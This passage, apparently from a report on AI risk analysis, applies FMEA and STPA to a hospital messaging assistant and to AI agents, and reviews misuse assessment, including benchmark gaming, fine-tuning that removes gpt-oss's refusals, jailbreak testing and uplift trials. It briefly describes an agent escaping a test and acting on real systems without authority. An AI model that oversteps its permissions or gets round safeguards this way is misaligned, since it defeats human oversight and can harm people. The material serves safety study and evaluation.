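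The agentic conduct row is about permissions. The hospital could train or instruct the assistant not to cancel appointments, but Pan and colleagues recommend limits that the system cannot override. They advise specifying its work as carefully as a junior employee's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". Without access to the cancel function, the assistant cannot cancel appointments even if it misinterprets the rule.

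One incident can involve all four levels, as in Pan and colleagues' example of cybersecurity tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. An agent finds a route out, continues past the point where it should have stopped, and affects real systems without authority, while the people running the test fail to oversee it properly. A team that recorded only the first fault would close that route and leave the other three problems in place.

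Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognises that it can't support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. By this standard, the hospital assistant doesn't fail when it hands an ambiguous message to the nurse, although doing so might lower an ordinary accuracy score. It could fail if it handed over so many messages that she couldn't keep up.

Their table lists 12 failure modes with causes, warning signs and controls, but it doesn't score severity, occurrence or detection, so a team has to assign those scores based on its own circumstances. Pan and colleagues describe their main safeguards for agents as sound engineering practice, but say nobody has yet measured how they affect reliability in real use.

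### The same reasoning applied to benchmarks

A hospital choosing a model would probably look at benchmark scores, which can also mislead it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's failure modes as the ways it could give people faulty information for real decisions. The researchers reviewed the public documentation of 26 language-model benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes and 196 ways of mitigating them. They call the resulting scoring system BenchRisk.

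The method covers five qualities: how fully a benchmark covers its subject, whether its results are correct, whether they are consistent, whether users can understand them, and how long the benchmark stays useful. Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case, but no score for detection. Mitigations lower the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points for how much the product of the two falls.

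For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their models until the score improves. This failure has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts access, which cuts the likelihood by 70 per cent and leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. It scores 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points for this reduction. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and scores no points.

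McGregor and colleagues found that each of the 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of the five qualities. Scores were worst for lasting usefulness. On a scale where 100 means that a benchmark mitigates all the known risk, 20 benchmarks scored 11 or less, including six that scored zero. This is partly because academics follow good scientific practice and publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, which also lets developers train models on them. Sixteen benchmarks also had no safeguards against defining a task too broadly to cover it properly.

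AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, followed by the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, with 61. No other benchmark averaged more than 51. But some of BenchRisk's creators also helped make AILuminate, and they drew up much of the original list of failures while working on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues flag their own benchmarks in the results and acknowledge that the method probably favours the benchmarks they examined first. AILuminate's lead is therefore weak evidence that its makers dealt with more problems than others did, though they may well have.

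The scoring involves a good deal of judgement. When five of the researchers separately assessed BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations and split three to two on 46. For the published scores, a second reviewer checked each assessment and reached agreement with the first. In future, McGregor and colleagues want benchmark makers to score their own work, because the makers know details that outsiders don't. The researchers will not require evidence for these scores, even though benchmark makers have the most reason to be generous.

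BenchRisk also adds up points across failure modes, which creates a problem similar to that of FMEA's product. A benchmark can get a respectable total by addressing several moderate failures but not a very serious one. Anyone relying on the benchmark for an important decision should look at the individual failures as well as the total.

ARC-AGI showed that the list was incomplete. The list included the danger of letting developers run a benchmark an unlimited number of times, but ARC-AGI's organisers had limited access to their private test. Entrants still ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years of competitions, and the organisers believe this was enough for entries to become tuned to that test. McGregor and colleagues have since proposed a new failure mode to cover tuning that happens despite limited access.

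## How are failures found when every component works as designed?

An FMEA table lists the ways each function can fail, so it tends to miss accidents in which nothing fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one involving Navy aircraft. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to switch to a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed his instructions and the software had worked as its designers intended, but apparently nobody knew about the switching feature.

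NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This behaviour was expected but wasn't in the software's requirements, so the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

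Studying components one at a time works if they behave the same way together as they do alone. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) points out that breaking a system into functions doesn't help analysts notice a missing one. Suppose that, for safety, the hospital has removed its AI assistant's ability to cancel appointments. If the nurse rejects a reply that mentions an appointment, nothing cancels the booking. The FMEA table has no row for this because it only lists failures of functions that exist.

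A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, covers some of these cases. Analysts take each flow in a system, such as the liquid in a pipe, and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to it. The hospital's flows are messages, replies and bookings. "No" could mean that a message never reaches the nurse, "more" that twice the usual number arrive on a Monday, and "late" that a reply arrives after the pharmacy has closed. Too many messages can overwhelm a nurse even if every part works. But Leveson and Thomas class HAZOP with the older methods, because analysts use it to trace a chain of events from each deviation.

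### Commands, feedback and constraints

In STPA, analysts treat safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It gives commands based on its picture of the current situation and receives feedback about their effects. If the picture is wrong, even a sensible controller can give a dangerous command.

Leveson and Thomas give the example of a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to add the missing feedback to the software, though the owners could also have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots.

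The hospital's analysis begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as harm to a patient or the exposure of private data. The team then writes down the hazards that could lead to those losses. One hazard is "a patient who needs care today is waiting, and nobody at the hospital knows". Two others are "a patient has medical instructions that are wrong for them" and "a patient has been given two different appointment times". "The model mislabels a message" is too narrow because it names one component, and the team might then overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", which doesn't specify what to prevent.

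Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, a condition the system has to maintain. For example, the hospital must know about every waiting patient who needs care that day.

Next, the team draws who controls what. Analysts usually use a diagram with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up, but a table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
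| Developer | Install a new version | The assistant | Scores on the developer's own test messages |
| Hospital managers | Set staffing and working rules | The nurse's work | Average time taken to answer a message |
| Nurse | Approve, change or reject a reply | What the patient is told | The draft and the patient's record |
| Assistant | Label a message urgent or routine | The order in which the nurse reads | None |
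| Assistant | Book an appointment | The clinic's diary | Confirmation of the booking |

The table already shows some problems. Managers can see that replies are getting faster, but not whether the nurse still reads them. The developer can change which patients she sees first without the hospital finding out.

### Testing each command in four ways

The team then considers how each command could lead to a hazard. It could be missing, wrong for the circumstances, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Here are two of the hospital's commands:

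| How the command goes wrong | Nurse approves a reply | Assistant books an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | She leaves an urgent reply unapproved when her shift ends | It makes no booking, although the reply promises one |
| Given wrongly | She approves a reply with a dangerous dose | It books next week for a patient who needs care today |
| Wrong time or order | She approves advice after the patient has become much sicker | It books before she has approved the reply |
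| Too long or too brief | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row doesn't apply because approving and booking are single acts. It would apply to suspending the assistant after a fault, since the hospital could end the suspension before anyone had fixed the problem.

Each entry has to include the circumstances that make the action dangerous, because booking an appointment is usually the right thing to do. Leveson and Thomas also say that these must be the actual circumstances, not what the controller believes them to be. "The nurse approves a reply that she wrongly thinks is correct" breaks this rule because it mixes the dangerous act with its cause, which the team looks for later.

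In STPA, an entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. In the FMEA, the team gave the dangerous dose a favourable detection score because the nurse would compare the reply with the record. In STPA, the assistant's wrong draft and the nurse's wrong approval are both problems to prevent. Rismani and colleagues explain that STPA doesn't focus on how likely failures are. It therefore leaves out the two scores most exposed to optimism, occurrence and detection. Leveson and Thomas report that real projects often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even when they have reasonable causes. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because they give no count and Leveson developed the theory behind the method. A drawback of leaving out likelihood is that the team can rank its findings only by the losses they could lead to.

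### Three scenarios at the hospital

Finally, the team writes scenarios that explain why each dangerous command might occur, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

The nurse might approve a dangerous reply because the earlier drafts were good. If one draft in 300 contains a serious mistake, there is about a 72 per cent chance that the first 100 contain none. After reading 100 good drafts, she could reasonably conclude that skimming is enough. If she then approves a bad one, she may never hear about it, so she continues to overestimate the assistant. Asking her to confirm every approval twice could make this worse, because people stop paying attention to prompts they see often.

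The early booking could harm a patient even if the nurse is careful. Suppose a man writes about a swollen leg. The assistant books him for Thursday and drafts a reply, and the booking software immediately texts him the time. The nurse recognises a possible blood clot, rejects the draft and tells him to come in today. He now has two conflicting instructions from the same hospital, and he may follow the more convenient one.

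In the third scenario, the developer responds to complaints about false alarms by releasing a version that reserves "urgent" for threats to life. The hospital uses the word for anything that needs an answer the same morning, so a woman with an infected wound now waits until the end of the day. The new version passes the developer's tests, and the nurse follows the hospital's procedure, but the two organisations no longer mean the same thing by "urgent". MIT researchers who applied STPA to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025 found related weaknesses, including unused or delayed feedback and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for.

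Each scenario leads to a constraint and a test:

| Scenario | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse approves without reading | She must not approve a reply that contradicts the patient's record | In a trial that sends nothing to patients, give nurses several weeks of good drafts, then add known mistakes and count how many they catch |
| The assistant books too early | No appointment may take effect before the nurse approves the reply | Reject 100 replies in a copy of the booking software and check that no appointments or text messages remain |
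| An update changes "urgent" | Every version must use the hospital's written definition | Run each new version on old messages that staff have labelled, and have a doctor review every one that changes from urgent to routine before installing it |

The constraints don't specify how to meet them. The hospital could meet the first by using the hourly reply limit from its premortem or by highlighting every dose beside the matching line in the record.

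Meeting the second constraint creates a new problem. The nurse reads routine messages at the end of the day, and by then the appointment may have gone to someone else. The assistant could hold the slot, but a hold has a duration, so the fourth kind of error applies. If the hold expires before the nurse reads the draft, she will approve a reply that promises an appointment the patient doesn't have. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis after each design change.

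### Setting limits on an AI agent's tools

Software can enforce some constraints directly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses steps adapted from STPA to work out such constraints for an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send an email.

In one example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the medical appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as designed.

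To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues listed the people affected and what they value, then reversed each value to get a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a delay is a loss. From these they derived two precise rules:

- An event's details are private to the people invited, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
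- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every person invited.

A separate program would check each tool use before it happens. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user, so users would see fewer prompts than if they had to approve everything. The program would need information on what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output can be trusted. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply this information as labels, through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

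They tested the idea on a mathematical description of the system, written in the Alloy language. Alloy's software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the people invited.

This shows that the rules work together in a simplified model with three tools. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce them on a real agent. The protection also depends on correct labels, since the rules would not block a medical appointment labelled "public". They suggest a cautious policy of blocking all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent probably has to list the events to find a clash, and it then couldn't send the notices that the second rule requires. They also suggest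 hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would avoid this conflict.

The hospital could enforce its booking rule in the same way, because the rule concerns the order of two recorded actions, but this kind of program could not make the nurse read.

### A controller whose rules nobody can read

A calendar agent's use of tools is easy to observe and interrupt. STPA is harder to apply to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A drone trained this way uses a neural network to turn sensor readings into movements, with no written rule or separate command for avoiding a tree.

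In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for such systems and tried it on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divided its mission into phases and focused on getting past trees. They treated "avoid the obstacle" as a command and listed four ways it could go wrong. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there was no tree, swerve too late, or swerve too weakly.

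An analyst can't find the causes by reading a neural network, so Senczyszyn and colleagues looked for them by experiment. They changed the wind and the arrangement of trees, then examined the flight paths. With a single tree, the drone's success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

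With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90 per cent. The main fault was a response that was either too weak or too strong. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. Such a statement of the conditions in which a safety claim holds is called an operating envelope.

The limit is useful, but the evidence that the drone is safe within it is weak. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. An ordinary success rate would not show this, but STPA identifies it as a hazard. The number of flights was also small. If there were 20 at each wind speed, as in the cases with published flight paths, a 95 per cent success rate means one failure. A drone that fails on average once in ten flights would still fail at most once in 20 about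 39 per cent of the time.

Senczyszyn and colleagues then changed the training to include more wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they did not report whether the drone improved. Their experiment therefore shows how to find weaknesses in a learned controller, but not that the process corrects them. They also acknowledge that they can link failures to conditions such as wind but do not know why the network responds badly to them. All the flights were simulated, so a real drone could have problems that did not appear in the tests.

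The hospital could study its assistant in a similar way. It could take a message about chest pain and move the symptom from the first line to the last, translate the message, or add an unrelated complaint, then record when the label changes. This would show where the assistant is unreliable, even if nobody can explain why.

### Where to draw the boundary and when to stop

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system boundary around whatever the designers can partly control. Analysts can still disagree about where that boundary lies, and their choice can change the result. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, by Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, applies STPA to the scores that many American doctors and pharmacists see for a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. States adopted these scores to prevent addiction and overdoses, but they are meant to reduce the illegal sale and misuse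 of prescriptions.

Refusing a risky prescription looks safe if the analysis covers only the score and the doctor, and leaves out what the patient does next. The refusal may push someone in pain towards more dangerous drugs. Opioid prescribing fell as states adopted monitoring programmes, while overdose deaths rose, though this doesn't prove that the programmes caused the deaths. Jatho and colleagues say they found the mismatch in the first steps of STPA, but other researchers had already identified it, so the team may have known where to look.

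A wider boundary also creates more work. Jatho and colleagues listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe commands for a police face-recognition system, even though they concentrated on a few parts of it. In a 2023 study of American laboratory data, MIT researchers interviewed 50 people and started from only two hazards, but found hundreds of unsafe actions and scenarios. The hospital team tests each of the five commands in its table in four ways, which makes 20 questions. If each question leads to two dangerous situations, and each situation has five possible causes, the team will have 200 scenarios to consider.

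The method has no rule for when the team has found enough to stop. Leveson and Thomas claim that their list of four ways a command can be unsafe is provably complete. But that claim doesn't cover the circumstances that make a command unsafe or the causes of an unsafe command, and several lists of causes in their own examples end with "etc." Senczyszyn and colleagues also say that their version of the method can't guarantee finding every scenario.

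Jatho and colleagues suggest including only as much detail as the team needs to control a hazard. The hospital could stop adding scenarios when new ones keep leading to constraints it already has. A nurse may approve a reply unread because she is tired, because the earlier drafts were good, or because her manager wants faster answers, and the same constraint covers all three.

How well this rule works depends on what the people applying it know. Jatho and colleagues warn that STPA relies more on a team's experts than conventional safety analysis does, and they found it valuable to have a sociologist among the machine-learning researchers. The Mars Polar Lander's software engineers could have written many scenarios and still missed the fatal one if nobody in the room knew that the legs gave false signals.

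## How is deliberate misuse assessed before release?

A person who misuses an AI system can try another approach if one fails, whereas the sensors on the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave the same false signal whatever the engineers did. Touzet and colleagues call the analysis of such misuse threat modelling, which means tracing how an adversary could deliberately cause harm.

Past failure rates are a poor guide to what an adversary will achieve. Suppose a hospital tests its assistant with 500 messages from people posing as patients, and the assistant reveals an appointment time in reply to one. That rate might be tolerable for accidents, but a violent ex-husband who wants to know where his ex-wife will be can keep writing. If each message had an independent 1-in-500 chance of working, 500 messages would give him a 63 per cent chance of success. He would probably do better, because he can learn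 from each refusal. Once he finds wording that works, he can reuse it or post it online.

The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the target. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that an OpenAI model would need 367 tries at each problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

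Developers can also overlook misuse because it has never occurred to them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how an arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak about how people could misuse such technology. "The thought had never previously struck us," Fabio Urbina and his three co-authors wrote afterwards. They tested the company's software and found that it could propose poisons as well as medicines, though they made none of the poisons. They had spent decades trying to improve human health, and said that people in their field were "not trained to consider" misuse.

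*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to Urbina et al., called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. Both papers could be right, since a misuse can be easy to overlook and still add little to the existing danger. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much it adds.

### Following one attack through

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the American standards agency, advises developers to list possible attacks before they train a model. For each attack, they should identify who might carry it out, what harm it could do, which tasks the attacker would need to complete and where the model would help. They should then consider what the attacker could do without the model and what obstacles already exist.

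Suppose a developer is assessing a language model that anyone can use through a website. One possible attack is CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as the head of a company and asks an employee to make an urgent payment. The attackers are a small criminal group that wants money. Their part of the assessment might look like this:

| Step | What the group can do already | What the model might add | What stands in the way |
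|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who pays the company's bills | Read its website and news about it | A quicker summary | Very little, because the information is public |
| Write as the chief executive | Reuse an old message, perhaps in clumsy English | Fluent text in many languages | The model may refuse, or an email filter may catch the message |
| Answer the employee's questions | Have somebody reply to each person | Fast replies to many people at once | The developer may notice and close the account |
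| Receive the payment | Use an accomplice's bank account | Very little | The company may require a second approval, or the bank may hold the money |

As NIST points out, an attacker often has to complete a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose half of the group's messages reach an employee, 40 per cent of those convince the employee, and 10 per cent of the resulting payments go through. The success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. If the model writes well enough that 60 per cent of the messages that arrive are convincing, the rate rises to 3 per cent.

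Suppose that companies start phoning the chief executive before paying into a new account, and that this halves the share of payments that go through. The success rate falls to 1.5 per cent, which is lower than before the model existed. A developer therefore can't judge the danger from the quality of the model's writing alone.

The developer also needs a separate assessment for each kind of attacker. A beginner working alone may gain most from better writing, while an organised group may already have good writers and gain more from being able to answer hundreds of employees at once.

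### Marginal risk

The rise from 2 to 3 per cent is part of the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what would exist without it. If *N* is the number of attempts and *p* is the share that succeed, the expected number of victims is *N* × *p*. Using 0 for the world without the model and 1 for the world with it, the marginal risk is

*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀.

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 2 per cent succeed, there are 20 victims. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, there are 30. But the model also saves the criminals time, so they may make more attempts. If attempts rise to 1,500, there are 45 victims. Even a well-run study that measured only success rates would count 10 of the 25 extra victims and miss the other 15.

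The number of attempts is hard to predict. NIST advises developers to consider how many malicious people there may be, what motivates them, and whether the model would let them act more cheaply or more often. Some of the new attempts may replace other crimes. If criminals gave up 300 romance scams that would have succeeded 2 per cent of the time, six fewer people would fall victim to those scams, and the net increase would be 19 victims instead of 25.

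The result also depends on what an assessor assumes would happen without the model. If a rival company's free model has already raised the number of victims to 45, a second, equally helpful model may add none. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a framework for making such comparisons explicit. Assessors identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. They then look for evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework gives no exact criteria for these steps. Two assessors could follow every step, agree that the model would add 25 victims, and still disagree about whether to release it.

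Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten releases each raise the number of victims by 5 per cent, no single release looks important, but together they raise it by 63 per cent. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers of downloadable models consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk.

### What each kind of test leaves out

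Developers and outside researchers use several kinds of evidence to estimate how much a model would help an attacker:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether the model can answer relevant questions | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Expert red teaming | Whether skilled people can get harmful help from the system | What beginners, or attackers with more time, would achieve |
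| Trials with people | Whether the model helps people complete a task | Later models, more practised users and the number of people who would try |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | What a capable attacker could turn the model into | How many attackers would go to the trouble |
| Safeguard tests | How hard it is to get past the protections | Methods that nobody has found yet |

Question sets are cheap, and NIST suggests using such tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer should move on to more expensive tests. But a low score can mean that the model refused to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, scored zero on one set of long biology questions for this reason. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent.

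Testing with single questions also misses how a crime develops over many steps. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute therefore wrote longer sequences of requests for romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. Mai (2026) explains that they chose these crimes because they are common and harmful. According to the institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the researchers ran more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. They posed as individuals with and without technical skills and as organised groups.

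Law-enforcement experts helped develop the scoring criteria. One score measured whether a fraudster could use the response directly, and 88.5 per cent of responses scored low. The other measured whether the response was more useful than a basic web search, and 67.5 per cent scored low. Only 5 to 7 per cent looked ready to use or showed specialist insight. Almost all of those came from open-weight models, which people can download and alter, after their safeguards had been weakened or removed. Newer and larger models were not consistently more helpful to fraudsters.

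The institute concluded that the models gave limited practical help. But its averages probably understate the help available to a determined fraudster, who can try several of the 14 models and keep using whichever one cooperates. The study also covered only text, while many newer frauds use artificial images, voices or video. Because the researchers scored the models' responses, their results could help to estimate a rise in the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, but not a rise in the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500.

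### Beginners in a laboratory

A trial with people can test whether they can use what a model tells them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

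Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for tasks that so few people could finish. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. But so few people in the internet group succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both trial groups did worse than predicted, but the trial can't rule out the roughly twofold benefit that the forecasters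 expected.

The AI group showed some signs of a smaller benefit. More of them succeeded at growing cells, the core task that most people managed (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group), but the difference just missed statistical significance. They also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Across the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group was ahead at 21. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

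During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a better question.

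Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't show how dangerous a model could be in the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More practised users might have gained more. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial also ended in August 2025, so it provides little evidence about models released since.

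### Training a model to do its worst

A skilled attacker might alter the model instead of only prompting it. Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry, because they cannot effectively stop misuse once people have downloaded the model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI investigated this danger before the company released gpt-oss.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role by fine-tuning gpt-oss (giving the existing model further training). This brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. They also tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

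In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models performed about equally well on average. The extra training improved hacking ability only a little. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests, and none could complete the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints.

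OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below "High", a danger level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues also found that, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. They hadn't given the rival models the same malicious training or tools, so those models could probably have done better. The comparison therefore overstates gpt-oss's marginal risk, and correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's case for release.

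The study was a much harsher test than counting how often the released version refuses. But its training data were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and its software tools were basic. It could also estimate the worst case only with the methods available in 2025, while anyone who downloaded gpt-oss that year can improve it with methods invented later. OpenAI designed the study, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model, so outside checks like SecureBio's are especially valuable.

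### Testing the safeguards

Companies that keep control of their models can rely on refusals, filters and account closures. To test these safeguards, NIST recommends giving red teamers a clear goal and at least as much information as an attacker would have. They should also have no incentive that conflicts with finding problems, which might exclude an employee whose bonus depends on the launch date. When the red team can't safely attempt the real crime, its substitute task should be no harder than the crime. If skilled people fail at an easier task, the safeguards are probably doing some good, but failure at a harder one doesn't rule out a successful attack.

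The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers they have in mind. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether all this is sufficient. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to call a disappointing result good enough afterwards. Developers need to repeat the tests because people keep inventing jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

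Some jailbreak will probably work. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that safeguards are improving but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Measuring how much skill and time a bypass takes is therefore more useful than asking whether one exists.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could use such measurements. The developer estimates how much effort a bypass takes, then how far that effort would deter real attackers. In the fraud example, if the safeguards deterred enough criminals to prevent 20 of the 25 extra victims a year, the residual risk from the model would be five victims a year. If somebody posted an easy jailbreak online, the number could rise towards 25 again. The institute therefore recommends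 looking for new jailbreaks for as long as the model is in use, for example by paying people to report them, and strengthening the safeguards if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

### Thresholds for release

A company also has to decide what results would change its plans. OpenAI and Anthropic address this in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI's sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In the 2025 version, which Wallace and colleagues quote, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" that lets them create known biological threats. This uplift is the help people get beyond what they could manage without the model, so the threshold depends on marginal risk.

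"Meaningful" is not defined numerically. If a model raised beginners' success rate from 6 to 9 per cent, one reviewer could call it a 50 per cent increase, while another could point out that 91 per cent still failed. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help counts as meaningful. Their trial wouldn't settle whether a model had crossed that threshold, because its results are compatible with both no benefit and a large one.

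Developers can release a model even after it crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 while treating it as High capability in biology and chemistry. The case for releasing such a model depends heavily on how well its safeguards work.

Developers don't have to follow government guidance on assessing misuse. NIST's guidelines are voluntary, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends in March 2025, when the agency stopped taking comments on its second draft. The British institute's guidance is also nonbinding, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, and safety institutes around the world use different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British institute test their models, but both have objected that it and its American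 counterpart lack common standards.

### Whether assessments overstate or understate the danger

The strongest evidence that assessments overstate the danger is the gap between test scores and practical results. AI models had already outscored experts on biology tests before Hong and colleagues' trial, but in the trial they gave beginners little measurable help with laboratory work. NIST acknowledges that an inexpensive test can suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. It also notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than a model does.

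Testers may have less time, money or expertise than a serious attacker. They usually test one model at a time, while an attacker can combine several. They may also leave out the number of attempts. Touzet and colleagues similarly say that assessments based on a model's abilities often miss how attackers behave and whom they target.

People disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer that would mislead a beginner, so a model could help the biologist but be of little use to the beginner. Hong and colleagues accept that benchmarks may overstate how useful AI is to untrained beginners while their own trial understates what more proficient ones could do.

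The methods for combining such evidence are also unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best way to model these risks. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways their systems might fail, but a general-purpose AI model has too many possible uses for anyone to make a similar list.

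Whether an assessment overstates or understates the risk probably depends on the crime. In laboratory work, beginners also need practical skill and materials, so question sets are likely to overstate how much a model helps them. In fraud, studies of individual responses are more likely to understate the harm, because language models make it easy to write to many more people.

NIST recommends checking such judgements by comparing earlier risk assessments with what happened after similar models came out. This is difficult for fraud because criminals try to conceal it and, as Mai notes, incident reports rarely include the name of the AI model used. A developer that predicted 25 extra victims might never find out whether its model had contributed to none or to 200.

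## How likely is a failure, and how much testing would show it?

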